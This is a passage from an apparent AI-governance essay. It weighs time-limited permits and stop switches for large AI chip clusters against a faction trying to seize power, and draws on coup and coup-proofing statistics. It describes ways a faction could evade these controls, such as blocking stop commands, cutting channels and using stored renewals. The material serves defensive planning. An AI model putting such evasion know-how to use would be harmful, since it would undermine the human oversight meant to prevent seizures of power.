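| 1 hour | 1 hour | 71.5 hours | 55% |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 69 hours | 12% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 60 hours | 3% |
| 3 days | 3 days | 36 hours | 1% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 15 hours | 0.5% |

A 24-hour permission would have expired well before the end of the Algerian revolt, but perhaps not before the end of the Turkish coup attempt. A six-hour permission would be better against a fast coup, but people cannot properly review a renewal four times a day. They would probably automate their signatures, and a program that signs by default would keep signing during a coup until somebody stopped it. A day seems a reasonable compromise for the largest clusters. Compared with a three-day permission, it would give a faction up to two days less use of a cluster, but a long accident would shut the cluster down for an average of one day longer.

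Most accidental interruptions should be much shorter than three days, and keyholders can keep them from stopping the chips by renewing permissions early. If they renew a 24-hour permission every 12 hours, no interruption shorter than 12 hours will stop the chips. If they renewed it only as it expired, a two-hour interruption would have about an 8 percent chance of stopping them. But renewing early also leaves a faction more time on the permission, at least 12 hours and an average of 18 instead of 12.

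### Independent channels

When cables fail, a licence renewal can be sent another way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for licences on physical media, so a courier could carry one to the site. A satellite link would be faster. Even a slow radio link might work in principle, because a digital signature can be as short as 64 bytes, which takes about ten seconds to send at 50 bits per second.

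That works only if a single signature can cover the whole cluster. The design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* uses a separate licence for each chip. At 64 bytes each, licences for Abilene's 400,000 chips would total about 26 megabytes. Sending them would take 47 days over the slow radio link, or about 20 seconds over a satellite connection at 10 megabits per second.

Extra communication channels help lawful users in an accident more than they help keyholders stop a faction. A faction that holds a data centre can unplug its satellite dish, or let renewals in and block stop commands. Jamming one site is also easier than jamming a whole country. In RFE/RL's *How Listeners Thwarted Radio Jamming in Czechoslovakia*, a listener recalls that local jammers reached only 20 to 30 kilometres. That range left gaps between towns, but it would easily cover a data centre.

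A second channel is independent only if no one can order both channels off. Myanmar's four mobile operators were not independent in this sense, because one authority could order them all off. At least one route to a cluster should therefore use a satellite operator that the host government cannot command. Local soldiers could still reach the operator's equipment on the ground, so few people should know where it is, as with the radio sets hidden near Constantine.

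### Renewals issued in advance

Keyholders could also sign several renewals ahead of time, as the officers did for the internet's root key in 2020, and store them near the cluster in case of an accident. But a faction that found them could use them too. Three stored renewals, added to the one already running, would let the faction run the cluster for up to four days, about as long as the Algerian revolt lasted.

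The reserve would be safer with people outside the site, such as a local judge, a hospital director and a foreign consul. Any two of them could release one day's renewal. They could see whether a storm or soldiers had cut the cables, which distant keyholders might not know. But a local faction could threaten them more easily, so the reserve should be small.

The stored renewals could cover only some of the chips. Keeping 5 percent of Abilene running might be enough for hospitals and emergency services, but by the same upper estimate it would also give a faction 85,000 AI workers. It would be safer to run essential services on small, separate clusters with permissions that last a week or more, and to apply the one-day limit to sites large enough to help a faction take over a country.

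## Statistics on coups against governments with divided forces

Strikes, broadcasts and soldiers who stalled helped defeat some famous coups, but famous coups are a poor guide to how often a defence works. Political scientists have therefore tried to list every coup attempt since the mid-twentieth century. They use these lists to study whether governments fared better when they used counterbalancing, which means dividing the armed forces into separate bodies that can check one another. Counterbalancing is the nearest historical equivalent to several independent developers of frontier AI.

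### Counting attempts

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, combined 14 earlier datasets, which together listed 2,141 possible coups, and checked the doubtful ones against news archives. They count an event as a coup attempt if soldiers or other members of the state elite openly and illegally try to remove the chief executive, and as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The 1991 Moscow coup counts as a failure because the plotters deposed Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of the attempts (49.7 percent) succeeded.

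The statistics exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. They also exclude executive coups, or self-coups, 52 of which were removed from the list of candidate events. President Yoon's declaration of martial law in 2024 would not count under this definition, nor would a head of state's use of AI to escape the courts and the legislature. The statistics therefore cover attempts to unseat a leader, which are only part of the danger from AI.

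The list has grown since 2011. *coups and regimes*, which used the version available in October 2024, gives 491 attempts and 245 successes, or 49.9 percent. In their latest update, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and said substantial revisions would follow.

Other researchers use different rules for counting coups. Singh's *Seizing Power* covers military coups from 1950 to 2000. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts only attempts by officers and requires the plotters to hold power for ten days. It compares its list with several others, including one by Monty and Donna Marshall. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has the longest list, which starts in 1945.

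| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

Datasets with similar totals can include different events. Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's coups and added 37 others. The Cline Center also lists 281 conspiracies, and counting those as failures would lower the success rate in its data from 54 to 41 percent. Historians are more likely to miss a failed coup than a successful one, so the true success rate is probably somewhat below half.

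### Who leads the attempt

The average success rate is about 50 percent, but it differs widely between groups of plotters. Albrecht and colleagues separate officers who already belong to the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, from all other officers. The elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts and the others in 29 percent.

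This division does not follow rank exactly. Colonel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt counts as an outsider's, although a general took part, and his 1954 coup counts as an insider's because he sat on the junta by then. Singh instead sorts plotters by rank into generals, middle-ranking officers who command the fighting units, and junior officers and enlisted men. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports Singh's finding that the chance of success rises with the leader's rank. Singh attributes this to senior officers' connections and influence, which make their bluffs more convincing.

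Senior officers are also the largest group among coup leaders, according to a study of 474 coups from 1950 to 2020 (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023, *Coup leaders*). Civilians led only a few.

Some of the gap may come from timing, since a chief of staff can wait for a good moment while a captain may act out of desperation. Even so, the figures support treating chief executives and senior officials as the most dangerous potential factions in AI. Controls that stop only engineers would miss these leaders and guard only against the counterparts of junior officers, whose coups usually fail.

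### Coup-proofing

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), an influential study, defines coup-proofing as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup, and finds five common elements in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The rulers gave critical posts to people tied to them by family, ethnicity or religion. They built a second armed force alongside the regular army, set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another, and encouraged technical expertise in the regular army. They also funded all of these measures.

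Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, according to Quinlivan. Hafez al-Asad then took power and was still president when Quinlivan wrote. Saddam Hussein was also still president of Iraq at that time.

A ruler who trusts only a small group of people cannot fill an army with them. Quinlivan calculates this limit for Asad's community, the Alawites, who made up 12 percent of Syria's population. About 11.4 percent of Alawites were men aged 20 to 39. If all of these men had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians, while controlling a population in open conflict can take 20 per 1,000. Asad therefore needed other Syrians in his army, and a loyal force to watch them. A loyal AI workforce could remove this limit on the size of a trusted force.

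Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his study cannot show how often coup-proofing fails. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, makes this criticism of many earlier studies of counterbalancing. A ruler might have survived because of oil money, luck or a weak opposition rather than coup-proofing.

### Whether attempts fail

Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, used more than 2,200 sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. It records who supervised each force, who served in it, what equipment it had and where it was stationed. She used these details to identify the forces outside military command that could act as a counterweight to the army. The data cover up to 5,500 country-years (a country-year is one country in one year) and include both governments that fell and those that survived.

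*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) reports that coup attempts are less likely to succeed when the government counterbalances the army with rival forces. De Bruin considered two possible reasons. Commanders of separate forces seldom meet, so plotters may find it hard to recruit them all in secret. Members of a rival force may also resist the coup because they expect the new rulers to demote or disband them.

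To distinguish between these reasons, De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed. The fear of losing out explained much more than the difficulty of coordinating, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her 2020 book. In the coordination model described earlier, the officer joined only if he thought the coup had more than a 75 percent chance of success. If he belonged to a rival force and expected half the gain, that threshold would rise to about 86 percent.

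De Bruin also checked whether army size could explain her results. It probably does not, because military strength was only weakly correlated with both coup success and counterbalancing.

*Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) reviews studies that measure divided forces in other ways and find different patterns. Powell (2012) found no significant link between the number of effective ground forces and the outcome of coups, but attempts succeeded less often in countries with paramilitary forces. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) found a turning point at two equally strong military organisations, beyond which further division was associated with a higher risk of coups. The economist Gutmann, commenting on De Bruin's book, wanted to see how De Bruin's results on coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing. The evidence that a second force helps to defeat coups is therefore fairly good, but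 it does not show that every additional force helps.

### Whether plotters try, and what a new force provokes

De Bruin found no link between counterbalancing and fewer coup attempts, but Powell's 2012 study found fewer attempts in countries with paramilitary forces, so whether counterbalancing reduces attempts remains open. Gutmann writes that his own research also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

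Creating a new force may even provoke a coup attempt. De Bruin found that the odds of an attempt rise in the following year, and she argues that officers resent the new rival. According to The Strategy Bridge, new popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk, but new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect.

Her case studies fit this pattern only partly. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and kept power. Mali's president set up a militia and lost power. Ghana's president also lost power, even though he had created a presidential guard, one of the types that looked safer in the statistics.

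A ruler has to weigh both effects. Suppose plotters attempt a coup in 6 percent of years and half of the attempts succeed, giving the ruler a 3 percent chance of losing power each year. If a second force cuts the success rate to 35 percent, the yearly risk falls to 2.1 percent. The force would do more harm than good only if it raised the yearly chance of an attempt above 8.6 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a force could be dangerous in its first year and still be worthwhile over ten years.

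### What regression can show

De Bruin's statistics are observational, since nobody can assign security forces to countries at random. Rulers who fear a coup have more reason to divide their forces. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) cites a large cross-national study by Belkin and Schofer, which found that regimes at higher risk of a coup have more coup-proofing units.

A simple comparison could be misleading. Suppose 100 rulers are under threat and 100 are secure, most of the threatened ones divide their forces, and doing so has no effect on the risk of a coup.

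| | Rulers with divided forces | Rulers with one force |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened, with a 10% yearly chance of an attempt | 80 | 20 |
| Secure, with a 2% yearly chance | 20 | 80 |
| Expected attempts in a year | 8.4 | 3.6 |

Divided forces would appear to more than double the number of attempts. Even if they actually halved every ruler's risk, the group with divided forces would still have more attempts, 4.2 compared with 3.6.

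Researchers use regression to try to correct for this by comparing governments that are alike in other respects, such as wealth and type of regime. This works only as well as they can measure the threat of a coup, which is difficult because plotters hide their plans. De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup, so her finding about the following year is weaker evidence than it first appears.

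Her finding about failed coups is more robust. If rulers divide their forces because they are threatened, one would expect them to lose more often, but they lose less often. A different bias could still explain the finding, because a ruler who can build a second army without being overthrown may be stronger in other ways.

Researchers disagree about when rulers divide their forces. Jin cites some studies that find more coup-proofing when the risk of a coup is high and others that find more when it is low. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym, 2025) found that dictators moderately increased counterbalancing after surviving a failed coup. It used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in one group of countries with changes in another over the same period. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster used data from 1976 to 2005 and found that rulers also copy counterbalancing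 from countries with a similar history of coups.

Some governments inherited divided forces instead of choosing them. France left paramilitary units in its former colonies, and many survived independence. Studying those countries could reduce the bias that arises because threatened rulers choose to divide their forces, although former French colonies differ from other countries in many other ways.

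### Civil war and weaker armies

The resistance that makes a coup fail can also turn it into a civil war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but an armed counterweight makes escalation more likely. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war. Powell also finds that efforts to inhibit coups generally increase the risk of civil war.

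Coup-proofing can also weaken a country against foreign enemies. Quinlivan argues that Iraq and Syria could not use their full military potential while their leaders diverted resources to protecting themselves. De Bruin cites later research by Caitlin Talmadge and Sheena Chestnut Greitens showing that coup-proofing can make armies less effective in battle and give security forces incentives to repress civilians.

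AI developers strong enough to resist one another might have similar problems. During a constitutional crisis, two of them could attack each other's computers, each believing it was defending the lawful government. Stop switches controlled by several outside bodies would provide a less violent way to end the dispute.

### From armies to AI developers

De Bruin's case studies suggest that if a faction captured one AI company, a rival that feared for its own survival would be more likely to help the government resist. A rival that expected the new rulers to remain good customers might wait to see who won.

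Her evidence applies less directly to keyholders, who can refuse but cannot fight. A six-of-nine rule works mainly by making a faction gather approvals, and the difficulty of coordinating mattered less in her cases. But a cryptographic rule is stricter than the obstacles those plotters faced, because a general can sometimes win while a rival force stays in its barracks, but a faction with only five key shares learns nothing about the key if the other keyholders do nothing.

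The comparison with armies also fails in some respects. A faction that steals another developer's weights can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas coup plotters cannot copy a rival regiment. Two developers may also rent chips from the same cloud company, and whoever controlled that company could cut off both, just as whoever controlled a shared ammunition depot could disarm two armies.

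No comparable data exist on seizures of AI, so nobody can calculate how much a second or third developer would reduce the risk. Most of the coup data also come from very different settings. More than two-thirds of the attempts on Powell and Thyne's original list were in Africa and the Americas, and only 12 were in Europe. De Bruin notes that her book concerns countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States.

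Although its cause is uncertain, the increase in coup attempts after a ruler creates a new force may still be a useful warning. If a government announces that an AI company's chief executive will lose sole control in a year, he has a reason to act before then. Introducing the new controls quickly, or before the models are powerful enough to help with a coup, would leave him less opportunity.

Rulers usually divide their forces to protect themselves, and the datasets count a failed plot against a dictator the same as one against an elected government. Saddam Hussein's rival forces watched one another, but they all answered to him. If a president could dismiss the heads of three AI developers, having three might likewise protect him from each of them, but it would not stop him from using them against the country.
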